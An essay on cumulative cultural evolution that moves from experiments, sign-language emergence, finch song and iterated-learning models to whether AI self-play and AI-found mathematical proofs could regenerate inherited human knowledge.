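In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) removed these intuitions to see how people did without them. They had 1,243 people spend about ten minutes playing an online game in which players combine items to make new ones. For instance, a stone and a branch might make an axe, which players can then use in further combinations. Players start with six items and can discover up to 178 more. Guessing soon becomes inefficient, because a player with only ten items can already try 285 combinations of up to three.

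Some participants saw pictures of the items and others saw abstract symbols, but the same combinations worked for both. Some played alone, and others played in groups of six and could look at one another's discoveries.

Groups that saw pictures found many more items than groups that saw symbols, and the difference was larger in groups whose members looked at one another's work more often. People who saw symbols and played alone did no better than a computer program that combined items at random. Those who played in groups gained less from one another's discoveries than the random programs did.

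Yaman and colleagues conclude that people innovate efficiently mainly because of their culture's accumulated knowledge, not general intelligence or reasoning alone. The experiment does show that people need some knowledge to reason from. But the symbols also gave participants nothing to reason about, since nobody can work out what two meaningless shapes will do together. And people may know from handling stones and branches that stones are hard and branches bend, without learning it from anyone. The pictures may also have helped because people designed the game, so its successful combinations make sense to people, which need not be true of combinations that work in nature.

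Another difference is that people can improve the wheel step by step, because a small change usually makes a small difference to its speed. In the game, most combinations produce nothing and give little hint of what to try next, so knowing what stones and branches are for is much more valuable there. People may therefore be able to refine an existing tool with little understanding but need more knowledge to think of a new one.

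### Specialists

A population can also know more than any of its members because they know different things. Among hunter-gatherers in central Africa, some people specialise in hunting elephants, composing songs or healing infants.

*Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* (Vinicius, Rizzo and colleagues, 2025) uses "social ratcheting" for the point at which specialists can no longer recreate their culture's products alone and come to depend on one another. A compass maker may rely on one person for brass screws and another for magnetised needles, and may be unable to improve the needle because he does not know how to make one.

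The simulations had 300 people in 15 groups, who made new tools by combining their own with a partner's. Combining tools of the same type produced small improvements, and combining advanced tools of different types produced leaps to a new stage. In some simulations each person could remember any number of tools, and in others only eight. In half of the simulations, people could also pass new tools on to relatives and other members of their group.

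| | Unlimited memory | Memory for eight tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New tools not passed on | Stage 3 | Stage 5 |
| New tools passed on | Stage 8 | Stage 12 |

The table gives the highest stage that any group reached. Vinicius and colleagues found it counterintuitive that people with worse memories made more progress. They suggest that a population can hold a large repertoire without any one member having to remember it all. The simulation's rules may also explain part of the result. When someone's memory was full, each new tool replaced their worst one, so they spent less time combining obsolete tools. Real people sometimes need old knowledge again, as sailors do when their instruments fail, but the simulation did not penalise forgetting in this way.

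With specialisation, N also has to be counted separately for each craft. Suppose that 5,000 people learn to build boats, and then 200 specialists take over. In Henrich's equation, this reduces the gain in each generation by β × ln 25, or about 3.2β. Boatbuilding will still improve faster than before if the specialists' extra practice reduces α by more than that. But because fewer people learn each craft, a few deaths can do more damage.

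### Why there is no percentage split

Henrich describes cumulative culture as the "joint product" of mental abilities and social conditions. In his equation, part of this is literally a product. The best person's lead over the average is β × ln N, so the benefit of a larger population depends on how much its members' results vary. If β counts as a rough measure of inventiveness, the lead looks like this:

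| | 100 learners | 10,000 learners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| β = 2 | 9.2 | 18.4 |

Suppose a population becomes more inventive and larger, so that the lead grows from 4.6 to 18.4, an increase of 13.8. If inventiveness rises first, it adds 4.6 and population growth adds the other 9.2, so inventiveness seems to account for a third of the increase. If the population grows first, inventiveness seems to account for two-thirds. If both rise together, neither figure is more correct.

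Not every ability multiplies in this way. A better memory might reduce α, which would add the same amount to skill per generation in a population of any size. But multiplication occurs outside Henrich's equation too. Yaman and colleagues also ran a simulation in which people could learn from others, use knowledge of which items belong together, or do both. Populations that did both built up about twice as many tools as those that only learned from others, because each discovery that people copied also taught them what to try next.

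It still makes sense to ask what would happen if one factor changed and the other stayed the same, but the answer depends on where the population starts. In the table, doubling inventiveness adds 4.6 among 100 learners and 9.2 among 10,000, so the same increase in individual ability has twice the effect in the larger population.

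## What people rebuild when the inheritance is cut off

A population that loses part of its culture still has its learning machinery, and its members still have one another. They may recover some of what they lost within a few years, some only after thousands of years, and some never. Deaf children with hearing parents provide one test of what people can rebuild, because many of them grow up around other people but without a language they can perceive.

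### Home sign

Such children communicate with their families by gesture, and over the years they develop these gestures into a system called home sign. In 1998 Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared four deaf children in the United States with four in Taiwan. The children strung gestures together in a regular order, for example by indicating an object before showing what happened to it. Their gestures were structured more like those of the children in the other country than like those of their own mothers.

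Home signers can develop regular patterns with very little help. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* followed a deaf Nicaraguan boy, Julio, from the age of 7 to 12. He rarely went to school, and his family gestured little with him. Yet, like signers of established sign languages, he came to use more complicated finger positions when his hand stood for an object than when it showed how someone holds one.

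However, home signers do not recreate everything in a language. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that when Turkish home signers described movements such as rolling down a hill, they showed the rolling and the descent in a single gesture about half the time, and only the path about 35% of the time. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported in 2011 that adult home signers in Nicaragua, who had jobs and handled money, could not reliably hold up the right number of fingers for sets of more than three. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that adult home signers also have trouble understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, even though they can watch people interact.

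One likely reason for these limits is that home signers have no community of users. Their hearing relatives use the gestures only with them, and no child learns the system from them as a first language.

### What Nicaraguan children added

Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another and no shared sign language. In the late 1970s, a special school in Managua expanded to take about 50 deaf pupils. By 1983 it had 251, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*. The teachers taught in Spanish, with little success, but the pupils developed signs to talk among themselves and kept meeting outside school. New children learned these signs every year.

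Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, studied how the language had changed. They showed a cartoon to 30 deaf signers, all of whom had started signing by the age of six, and filmed them retelling the story. They also filmed the gestures of ten hearing people who told it in Spanish. They looked at how each person described movements with both a manner, such as rolling, and a path, such as going down. Manner and path occur together in a real movement, but languages usually separate them, as English does in "rolling down".

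| Group | Manner and path at once | Manner and path in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearing people's gestures | 100% | 0% |
| Signers who began before 1984 | 73% | 27% |
| Signers who began in 1984–1993 | 32% | 78% |
| Signers who began after 1993 | 38% | 73% |

Some rows add up to more than 100% because a single description could do both. Separating manner and path at first loses information, since "roll, descend" could mean that the cat rolled and then went down. Some signers solved this by repeating a sign, as in "roll descend roll", to show that both happened together. They used the same pattern for other combinations, such as "cat climb cat". Signers from all three groups used this pattern, but the hearing people's gestures never combined manner and path this way.

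The children who arrived from 1984 onwards therefore regularly did what the earliest signers did only sometimes. In *Children Creating Language* (2001), an earlier study of how signers used space, Senghas and Marie Coppola also found that new grammatical regularity came from the youngest learners. The earliest signers still mostly used the older form, even after many years among people who used the newer one. Senghas and colleagues conclude that the ability to break signs into parts and recombine them declines after childhood. This is plausible, but adults may also keep their old way of signing for social reasons. The later children also had more people to learn from. With only ten signers in each group, the percentages are rough.

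These children's signs came partly from hearing people's gestures. *From Seed to System* (Kocab, Senghas and Pyers, 2022) investigated whether the facial expressions that mark questions in the language have the same origin. But none of the hearing people's gestures expressed the manner and path of a movement in sequence, so the children did not copy that from them.

Other new sign languages have taken a generation longer than Nicaraguan Sign Language to develop some grammatical devices. Central Taurus Sign Language arose in Turkey about 50 years ago. According to *Thematic roles*, its first generation of signers had no consistent way to show who did what to whom, but the second and third generations did. Even the earliest Nicaraguan signers used word order to show this when a person acted on an object.

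### Finches that learn from isolated finches

A male zebra finch learns his song from adult males. If he grows up without hearing one, he sings an abnormal song with long, monotonous or stuttering notes and an irregular rhythm. Fehér, Wang and colleagues, in *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch* (2009), tested what happens when young birds learn from a male raised this way. They put 13 young males, one at a time, in soundproof chambers with unrelated males that had grown up in isolation. Some pupils later became tutors, and the researchers continued some of these lines for up to five generations.

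The pupils copied nearly all of their tutors' syllables, but the changes they made brought the song closer to that of normal finches. They reproduced short syllables accurately and shortened long ones, in one case from 367 milliseconds to 243. If a single syllable dominated the tutor's song, the pupil sang it less often.

The average scores that Fehér and colleagues report show how much of the difference between isolated and normal birds disappeared:

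| Feature of the song | Gap closed by first pupils | Gap closed by later pupils |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound of the notes | 59% | 75% |
| How long sounds stay the same | 57% | 77% |
| Rhythm | 31% | 44% |

The later group had only eight birds and combined several generations, so its averages are uncertain. In that group, the sound of the notes no longer differed significantly from normal, but the other two features still did. The researchers also started a small colony with one isolated male and three females. Song there moved towards normal too, and rhythm changed the most, perhaps because the young birds also picked up sounds from siblings and females.

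Fehér and colleagues explain the results with a simple model in which a pupil's song depends partly on his tutor's song and partly on the pupil himself. If each pupil keeps a share *c* of his tutor's deviation from normal, the deviation after *n* generations is *cⁿ* times the original. When *c* is 1, songs have no tendency to return to normal, and copying errors make them drift without limit. Fehér and colleagues estimated *c* at 0.86 for the sound of the notes. At that rate, more than half of the deviation would remain after four generations, which fits poorly with the faster change in the table. The estimate came from only 13 pupils, and the direction of change is much clearer than its speed.

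Ofer Tchernichovski, one of the researchers, said in a City College of New York news release, "Culture appears to be encoded in the birds." This is true of the song's general form, but the particular syllables came from the founding tutor. A lost local song does not return in the same way. When young regent honeyeaters in Australian zoos stopped learning the song typical of wild birds in the Blue Mountains, conservationists had to teach it to them. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* reports that only two males in the zoo population, both from the wild, sang it at the start of the tutoring programme, and 32 sang it by the end.

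### The mathematics of a chain of learners

In iterated learning, each learner learns from the previous learner's output, as the finches did. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes how researchers model this process with Bayes' rule, which specifies how a learner should combine a prior with new evidence.

Suppose there are only two languages, A and B. Speakers of A say "a" and speakers of B say "b", except that each makes a mistake and says the other with probability *e*. Every learner begins with a prior of 0.6 for A, hears one signal from the previous person in the chain, and then adopts a language. By Bayes' rule, the learner's belief that the language is A becomes

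after "a": 0.6(1 − *e*) / [0.6(1 − *e*) + 0.4*e*]

after "b": 0.6*e* / [0.6*e* + 0.4(1 − *e*)]

If *e* is 0.1, these are 0.931 and 0.143. If *e* is 0.45, the signal is hardly informative, and they are 0.647 and 0.551.

The learner still has to choose a language. One possibility is to choose in proportion to belief, so that a learner who is 93.1% sure of A adopts it 93.1% of the time. If *e* is 0.1, someone learning from a speaker of A then adopts A with probability

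0.9 × 0.931 + 0.1 × 0.143 = 0.852

and otherwise, with probability 0.148, switches to B. Someone learning from a speaker of B adopts A with probability

0.1 × 0.931 + 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.222

Across many such chains, the share of A speakers stops changing when as many people switch from A to B as from B to A. This happens at 60%, because 0.6 × 0.148 and 0.4 × 0.222 are both about 0.089.

Learners might instead always pick the more likely language. If *e* is 0.1, they adopt whichever language they hear, so mistakes cause equal numbers of switches in each direction and the share of A settles at 50%. If *e* is 0.45, A is more likely even after they hear a "b", so every learner adopts A, whatever the previous person spoke.

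| How learners choose | *e* | Chance of switching from A to B | Chance of switching from B to A | Final share of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to belief | 0.1 | 0.148 | 0.222 | 60% |
| In proportion to belief | 0.45 | 0.396 | 0.594 | 60% |
| Always the likelier language | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Always the likelier language | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

When learners choose in proportion to belief, *e* affects only how quickly the chains' starting point loses its influence. If everyone starts with B and *e* is 0.1, the share of A reaches 22% after one generation and 54% after five. If *e* is 0.45, the share of A reaches 59% after one generation.

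Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved the general version of this result in 2007. If all learners share a prior and each chooses a language with probability equal to their degree of belief in it, the chain eventually produces each language with the probability the prior assigns it, whatever language came first. Psychologists can therefore use chains to measure people's priors, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the method to language models.

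In *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007), Kirby, Mike Dowman and Griffiths studied learners who pick the likeliest language. The learners slightly preferred regular languages to irregular ones, but the final languages were much more regular than this preference suggested. Strengthening the preference did not change the result. The result depended on how much each learner heard, because learners with less evidence rely more on their prior. In the two-language example, if learners hear three signals instead of one when *e* is 0.45, they choose B only when all three are "b", and the share of A falls from 100% to about 90%.

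In all these models, learners eventually lose whatever the first speakers knew unless their priors favour it. A chain of such learners could restore a way of building sentences, but it would soon lose the design of a compass. Learners in Henrich's model could improve a skill because they copied the most successful person, whereas learners in these models don't check which language works better.

### Chains of people

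Chains of human learners in the laboratory can change as quickly as the finches' songs did. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts a 2007 experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which each person learned how two quantities were related and then produced examples for the next person. Whatever relationship a chain started with, people came to treat it as a rising straight line within one to four generations.

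Tendencies that are weak in each person can also add up. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments with artificial languages that varied unpredictably. Individual adults reproduced most of this variation, but it disappeared after several generations of learners. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, chains of learners moved towards the ways real languages divide up colours. Languages with only three colour terms, for example, usually have one for light colours, one for dark and one for reddish.

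Pressure to be easy to learn does not by itself produce a useful language. In 2008 Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith taught people random names for moving coloured shapes. There were 27 combinations of colour, shape and movement, and each person saw the names of only about half of them before naming them all. The next person learned from these answers. The languages became easier to learn mainly by losing words, until many of the moving shapes shared a name.

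Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, reviews later versions in which people also had to communicate. When pairs used the language to tell each other which scene they meant, and new pairs then learned it from them, the names gradually came to be built from reusable parts, such as one for the shape and one for the colour. The names stayed arbitrary when the same pair kept using the language and nobody new learned it.

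This may help explain why home sign and Nicaraguan Sign Language turned out differently. The pupils in Managua needed to understand one another, and new children learned from them every year. Home signers also need people to understand them, but nobody learns the language from them from scratch. The comparison with the experiments is imperfect, because the participants already spoke a language with reusable parts, while the first pupils in Managua did not.

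### Are weak biases enough?

If people can turn a slight preference into a nearly universal feature of language, that feature is poor evidence of a strong inborn rule. In 2016 Bill Thompson, Kirby and Smith took this argument further by asking which preferences natural selection would produce. In their simulations, genes set each learner's inborn preference between two languages, and learners had more children if they spoke the same language as others. Some populations began with no preference, and others began able to learn only one of the two languages. In both cases, almost everyone ended up speaking the same language, with only a very weak inborn preference for it.

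The two-language example shows why. If *e* is 0.45 and learners pick the likelier language, a prior of 0.56 and a prior of 0.99 always lead to the same choice. A gene that strengthens the preference therefore brings no advantage, so natural selection does not maintain it and mutations gradually remove it. But selection does favour some preference in the right direction. When Thompson and colleagues removed cultural transmission from the model, strong constraints did evolve.

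The University of Edinburgh's *Language can't be hard wired in the brain* (2016) went beyond what the models show when it said that the strong nativism of some theories "simply can't evolve". If learners choose each language in proportion to how likely they believe it is, a stronger prior changes how many of them speak language A, so natural selection can act on the prior's strength. Smith also describes models in which strong constraints evolve because they help children learn faster.

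In a model by Nick Chater and colleagues, an unbiased child needs two tries on average to learn a feature of grammar. A biased child needs 1.25 tries on average if the feature matches the bias and five if it does not. The bias therefore saves time only if the language has the matching feature more than 80% of the time. Chater and colleagues concluded that genes cannot keep up with features that change quickly. De Boer and Thompson later showed that this conclusion depends partly on assuming that a wrong bias slows learning much more than a right one speeds it up.

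In *Restrictiveness matters*, a reply to Kirby's article, Adger (2017) accepts that iterated learning shapes languages but denies that weak, general biases are enough. He argues that Nicaraguan Sign Language became complex too quickly for small preferences to have accumulated, and that home signers develop some grammar without any chain of learners. He also points to word orders that seem never to occur. Many languages put "these", "three" and "green" before the noun in that order, as English does in "these three green apples", but none is known to have the reverse order before the noun. Adger thinks a language with that reverse order would be just as simple and expressive, so a specific inborn constraint must rule it out.

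Home sign is the best evidence for his view, because it shows that a child can produce some structure alone. The speed of change in Nicaragua is less decisive, because rapid change can come from poor input as well as from a strong bias. The earliest signers were inconsistent, and a learner who gets inconsistent input relies heavily on her prior. When *e* is 0.45, a chain of learners loses almost all trace of its starting language in one generation, even with a prior of only 0.6.

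People may supply the missing word order partly from regularities in the world. Jennifer Culbertson, Marieke Schouwstra and Kirby argued in 2020 that properties such as colour are closely tied to particular kinds of object, whereas numbers and words like "this" go with almost anything. If people put the most closely related words together, "green" will end up nearest to "apples". The tendency to group words this way would still have to be inborn or appear early, but it would not have to be specific to grammar.

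The strength of the original bias is also hard to infer from the end of a chain. A chain that becomes completely regular may have amplified a weak preference, or revealed a strong one that individual learners had set aside because they had plenty of evidence. In another reply to Kirby, *The continuing legacy of nature versus nurture in biolinguistics*, Bowling (2017) objects to dividing the credit between biology and culture at all, since language depends on how they interact.

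### What comes back apart from language

People also have to rediscover knowledge about the world, such as how to grow food. If an invention reappears mainly because of how minds work, it should appear quickly in almost any community. If it depends on the world, it should appear only where conditions suit it. If it depends on a particular history, most separate populations should never invent it, or should solve the same problem differently.

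People invented farming many times. In 2014, Greger Larson and colleagues reviewed the evidence and counted at least 11 regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals. The Americas are the clearest test, because people settled there before anyone farmed and then had almost no contact with the rest of the world for thousands of years. People there domesticated maize, squash and potatoes, while people in southwest Asia domesticated wheat and barley.

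Farming appeared very late in human history, and then people in several distant regions took it up. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the climate of the last ice age had made farming practically impossible, because it was dry and changeable and the air held too little carbon dioxide for plants to grow well. That climate would explain the late start better than a change in people's minds would. It does not explain why farming began thousands of years later in some regions than in others, or why some populations never took it up. The available plants and animals, the number of people to feed and what people already knew must also have mattered.

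Writing came back less often. People invented it independently in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica (southern Mexico and nearby parts of Central America), and probably in Egypt too. The dates below are approximate:

| Region | Start of farming (years ago) | First writing (years ago) | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Southwest Asia | 11,000 | 5,300 | 5,700 years |
| China | 9,000 | 3,200 | 5,800 years |
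| Mesoamerica | 9,000 | 2,500 | 6,500 years |

The similar intervals suggest that farming societies tend to develop a need for writing as they grow, but there are only three cases, and the intervals depend on what counts as the start of farming. Other farming societies never developed writing. People in the highlands of New Guinea farmed for about 7,000 years without it. The Inca ran an empire of millions of people and had much the same need for records as the Mesopotamians, who pressed signs into clay, but the Inca kept their accounts on sets of knotted cords called khipus.

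How often an invention recurs therefore depends on how broadly one describes it. Record-keeping arose more often than writing, and no two peoples independently invented the same written characters. Similarly, the finches recovered the general form of their species' song but not a particular song, and deaf children around the world put their signs in a regular order, though the signs themselves differ.

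People reinvented only part of some technologies because the rest was less useful where they lived. Craftspeople in ancient Mexico made small clay animals with wheels, so they understood how a wheel turns on an axle. They did not build carts, probably in large part because they had no oxen or horses to pull them. The lack of carts is therefore poor evidence that the wheel is a difficult idea.

The alphabet is a better example of dependence on history. Nearly all alphabets descend from one that speakers of a Semitic language created in or near Egypt almost 4,000 years ago, using signs based on Egyptian hieroglyphs. Scholars in Korea designed a very different alphabet in the 1440s, but they already knew other scripts that represent sounds. Even a single origin does not prove that an invention is hard to repeat, because people who can borrow a useful idea have no reason to invent it again.

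People may also recreate something much faster if they know it is possible. In the early nineteenth century, Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, saw that white Americans communicated through marks on paper. He first tried to make a sign for every word, then switched to signs for syllables. After about 12 years he had a working system of around 85 characters, and thousands of Cherokee soon learned to read it. He had no one to teach him how writing worked, but unlike the inventors of writing in Mesopotamia, he knew it was possible.

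People who share much of the same knowledge often make the same discovery at nearly the same time. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed in the late seventeenth century. Newton and Leibniz had read many of the same mathematicians, so their example shows that calculus was within reach of someone with that inheritance, but not how long people would take to reach it again if they had also lost algebra and geometry.

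## Whether more computation could replace inherited culture

Nobody can rerun the seventeenth century to see how long mathematicians would have taken to find calculus without algebra and geometry. Computers can rerun some other discoveries, and much faster than people made them. They therefore offer a way to test the premise that a learner with more compute could regenerate what culture supplies. The argument for this premise has three steps:

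1. Culture stores the results of search. People tried many ways of building boats and preparing roots, and taught their children the ways that worked.
2. A learner with enough compute can repeat a search.
3. A strong enough learner could therefore do without the store.

The history of AI makes this argument attractive. According to *What General Intelligence Requires*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that computation has driven progress more reliably than assumptions built in by hand. But a program can do without its programmers' assumptions and still depend on data that other people collected, as translation programs usually do.

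Each step of this argument needs qualifying. Some of culture did not come from a search for something better. The Romans, for example, did not arrive at *canis* as their word for a dog by trying other words and finding them worse. Repeating a search also requires a way to find out which candidates work, and more computation can generate more candidates but cannot always test them. Even if a learner could rebuild all of inherited culture, copying it might still take much less effort.

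### Three kinds of knowledge

Calculation can recover an answer only if something the learner already has determines it. By that test, knowledge falls into three kinds:

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What a learner needs to recover it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derivable from rules | A winning line of play in a board game | The rules and enough calculation |
| Empirical | Which roots are poisonous | Observations or experiments |
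| Arbitrary or historical | The Latin word for "dog" | A record, or traces left by the past |

No amount of computation could recover Latin if it had left no descendants, writing or borrowed words. A computer could list all of the five-letter strings in the 23-letter Roman alphabet, about 6.4 million, including *canis*, but nothing in the list would mark *canis* as the word for a dog. Linguists can reconstruct a good deal of spoken Latin from words in its descendants, such as Italian *cane* and French *chien*, and more compute might help them learn more from such evidence.

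Most skills mix the three kinds. On a compass card with 32 points, geometry fixes the angle between neighbouring points at 11.25 degrees. Somebody had to notice that magnetite lines up with the earth's magnetic field. The choice of 32 points is a convention, and another number would have worked.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) note in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that a fixed calculation cannot create information about its subject, but can make the information easier to get at. For example, the number 8,051 already determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but most people would need some time to find them. Likewise, a learner with a lot of compute can learn more from existing observations than others have.

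In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet ought to be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that place. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it does not exist. Einstein's reasoning produced a theory of gravity that accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915, but he could check the theory against Mercury only because astronomers had measured its orbit carefully.

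### Go without human games

In the game of Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Over thousands of years, players have built up a large stock of openings, tactics and proverbs. AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, learned from the games of human experts before it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. Its successor of 2017, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned by playing against itself:

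1. A neural network takes in the position on the board and estimates how good each move is and who will probably win. Its weights are random at first, so these estimates are worthless.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network as a guide. This search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the winner of each game. The improved network then guides a better search.

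After three hours, AlphaGo Zero played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It rediscovered several standard sequences of corner moves and came to prefer new variations on some of them. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in its training.

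Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert games. This inherited human knowledge gave it an early advantage over the self-taught player, and it remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say the program accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. It did so by repeating the human search for good play on a similar scale. Silver and colleagues say that humanity's knowledge of Go came from millions of games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 1,300 years. A larger version played 29 million games in 40 days, or about 7,900 years' worth at that rate.

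The program could play so many games because Go is unusually easy to simulate. The researchers gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could work out exactly what each move would lead to and who had won, without waiting for real-world results. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games in which both players can see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss.

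AlphaGo Zero also inherited a great deal from computer science, though not from Go players, and its algorithms were a product of cumulative culture. Its network followed designs for recognising images, and its search method came from earlier Go programs. The team had tuned the search settings in a preliminary run. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reports Silver's remark to the news agency AFP that algorithms had mattered much more than massive amounts of data and computation.

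### What a second search finds

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a program called AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues later examined what AlphaZero's network had learned about chess. The network first learned to value the pieces much as human players do, and only later gave much weight to subtler things, such as the safety of the king.

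AlphaZero reached this knowledge by a different path from human players. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players took up other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero began by treating all first moves as equally good and then narrowed its choice. The comparison is rough because the human records come mostly from strong players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

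Separate training runs also settled on different moves. In one famous opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues found that, of four AlphaZero runs, two ended up choosing one reply and two the other, each with a probability of more than 85%. So even in a game with precisely defined rules, part of a tradition can be arbitrary, and repeating the search may produce an equally good tradition instead of the original one.

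AlphaZero also found ideas that people had missed. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach some of these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. To find the ideas, they looked for patterns in the network's activity that distinguished AlphaZero's chosen line of play from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

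In one position, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, so that Black would drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles of this kind unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles that illustrated the same ideas:

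| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters improved from 25% to 47%. With so few players and no comparison group, this is only a proof of concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or that the players may have just learned to look for strange moves. If the teaching worked, however, the grandmasters acquired the ideas without repeating AlphaZero's search. People can pass on a machine's discoveries as they do any other part of their culture.

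### Mathematics that builds on mathematics

Mathematical proofs can also be derived, and here AI has gone well beyond games. The 3-SAT problem has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each mention at most three of them. The task is to find out whether any assignment of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the combinations takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. The exponential time hypothesis held that the time needed in the worst case is exponential, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

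Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this. The exponent in its method's running time becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. If the exponent were the square root of *n*, which is a hypothetical example and not the paper's result, a problem with 100 variables would take 2¹⁰ steps, about a thousand, instead of 2¹⁰⁰. An internal Claude model discovered the method, and the proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

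The discovery shows that a better idea can replace an enormous amount of calculation in a search. Anyone who learns the new method can use it without rediscovering it. The paper first appeared with a label describing its text as mostly AI-generated and only partly understood by people. People also follow recipes for manioc without knowing what each step does, but it took generations of use to show that those recipes worked, whereas a computer can check the paper's proof.

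These results do not show that a machine could rebuild mathematics without inherited knowledge. The models had learned from human writing, including mathematics, and people had posed the problem. The paper on 3-SAT lists 92 references. Samoilova (2026) reports on the Russian science site N + 1 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuted the hypothesis independently and at the same time. The two companies' models had probably learned from much of the same earlier work, as Newton and Leibniz had.

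Another result from 2026 illustrates how much searching a model may do even with this inheritance. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a function linked to the prime numbers equals zero. The model tried 650 ideas without success. After another prompt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new bound related to these points. It produced 31 million tokens of output in all.

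Claude solved an open problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks. Knuth called this a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The result is strong evidence that AI can extend human knowledge. To test whether AI could regenerate that knowledge, researchers must first withhold it, as they do with vintage models, which train only on text from before a chosen date.

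### A recipe that takes ten years to test

Empirical knowledge can be slow to acquire however fast the learner thinks. Suppose a root is poisonous unless people prepare it correctly. There are ten possible steps, such as soaking or peeling, and the cook can include or omit each one, which gives 1,024 possible recipes. Only one is safe. The poison builds up so gradually that a group has to eat the food for ten years to find out whether it is harmful.

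| Groups that share their results | Longest time to find the safe recipe |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,240 years |
| 32 | 320 years |
| 1,024 | 10 years |

A single group would need about 5,100 years on average to find the recipe by trial, while a group that inherits it needs no trials. More groups would speed up the search by collecting more observations at once, but they would have to communicate. Otherwise, one group would stay healthy and the other 1,023 would never learn why.

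A faster brain would not help the single group much. The group could list all 1,024 recipes in a moment, but it would still have to wait to see whether people got ill.

Better reasoning helps more if the steps have separate effects. Suppose each mistake adds a visible amount of harm. One group could then eat a starting recipe while ten others each changed a different step. Comparing each group with the first would show which changes were improvements, and so reveal the correct recipe. This plan needs 11 groups instead of 1,024, but it still takes ten years. If every recipe with a mistake is equally poisonous, the comparison can't show which changes were improvements unless one of the 11 recipes happens to be correct.

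A laboratory test for the poison would save far more time. If each test took an hour, one person could check all the recipes in about 43 days. But somebody would first have to identify the poison and learn how to measure it, which takes chemistry that earlier generations worked out by experiment. A learner who used the test would therefore still rely on inherited knowledge, though of chemistry rather than food.

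### Simulation and experience

A simulation can replace experiments if it contains the right rules and starts from the right facts. In Go, programmers can supply both completely. Weather forecasters understand the physics of air well, but they still need new measurements every day because they cannot work out from physics alone how warm it is over the Atlantic this morning. A simulation of the poisonous root would have to include how the poison affects the body, which the cooks do not know.

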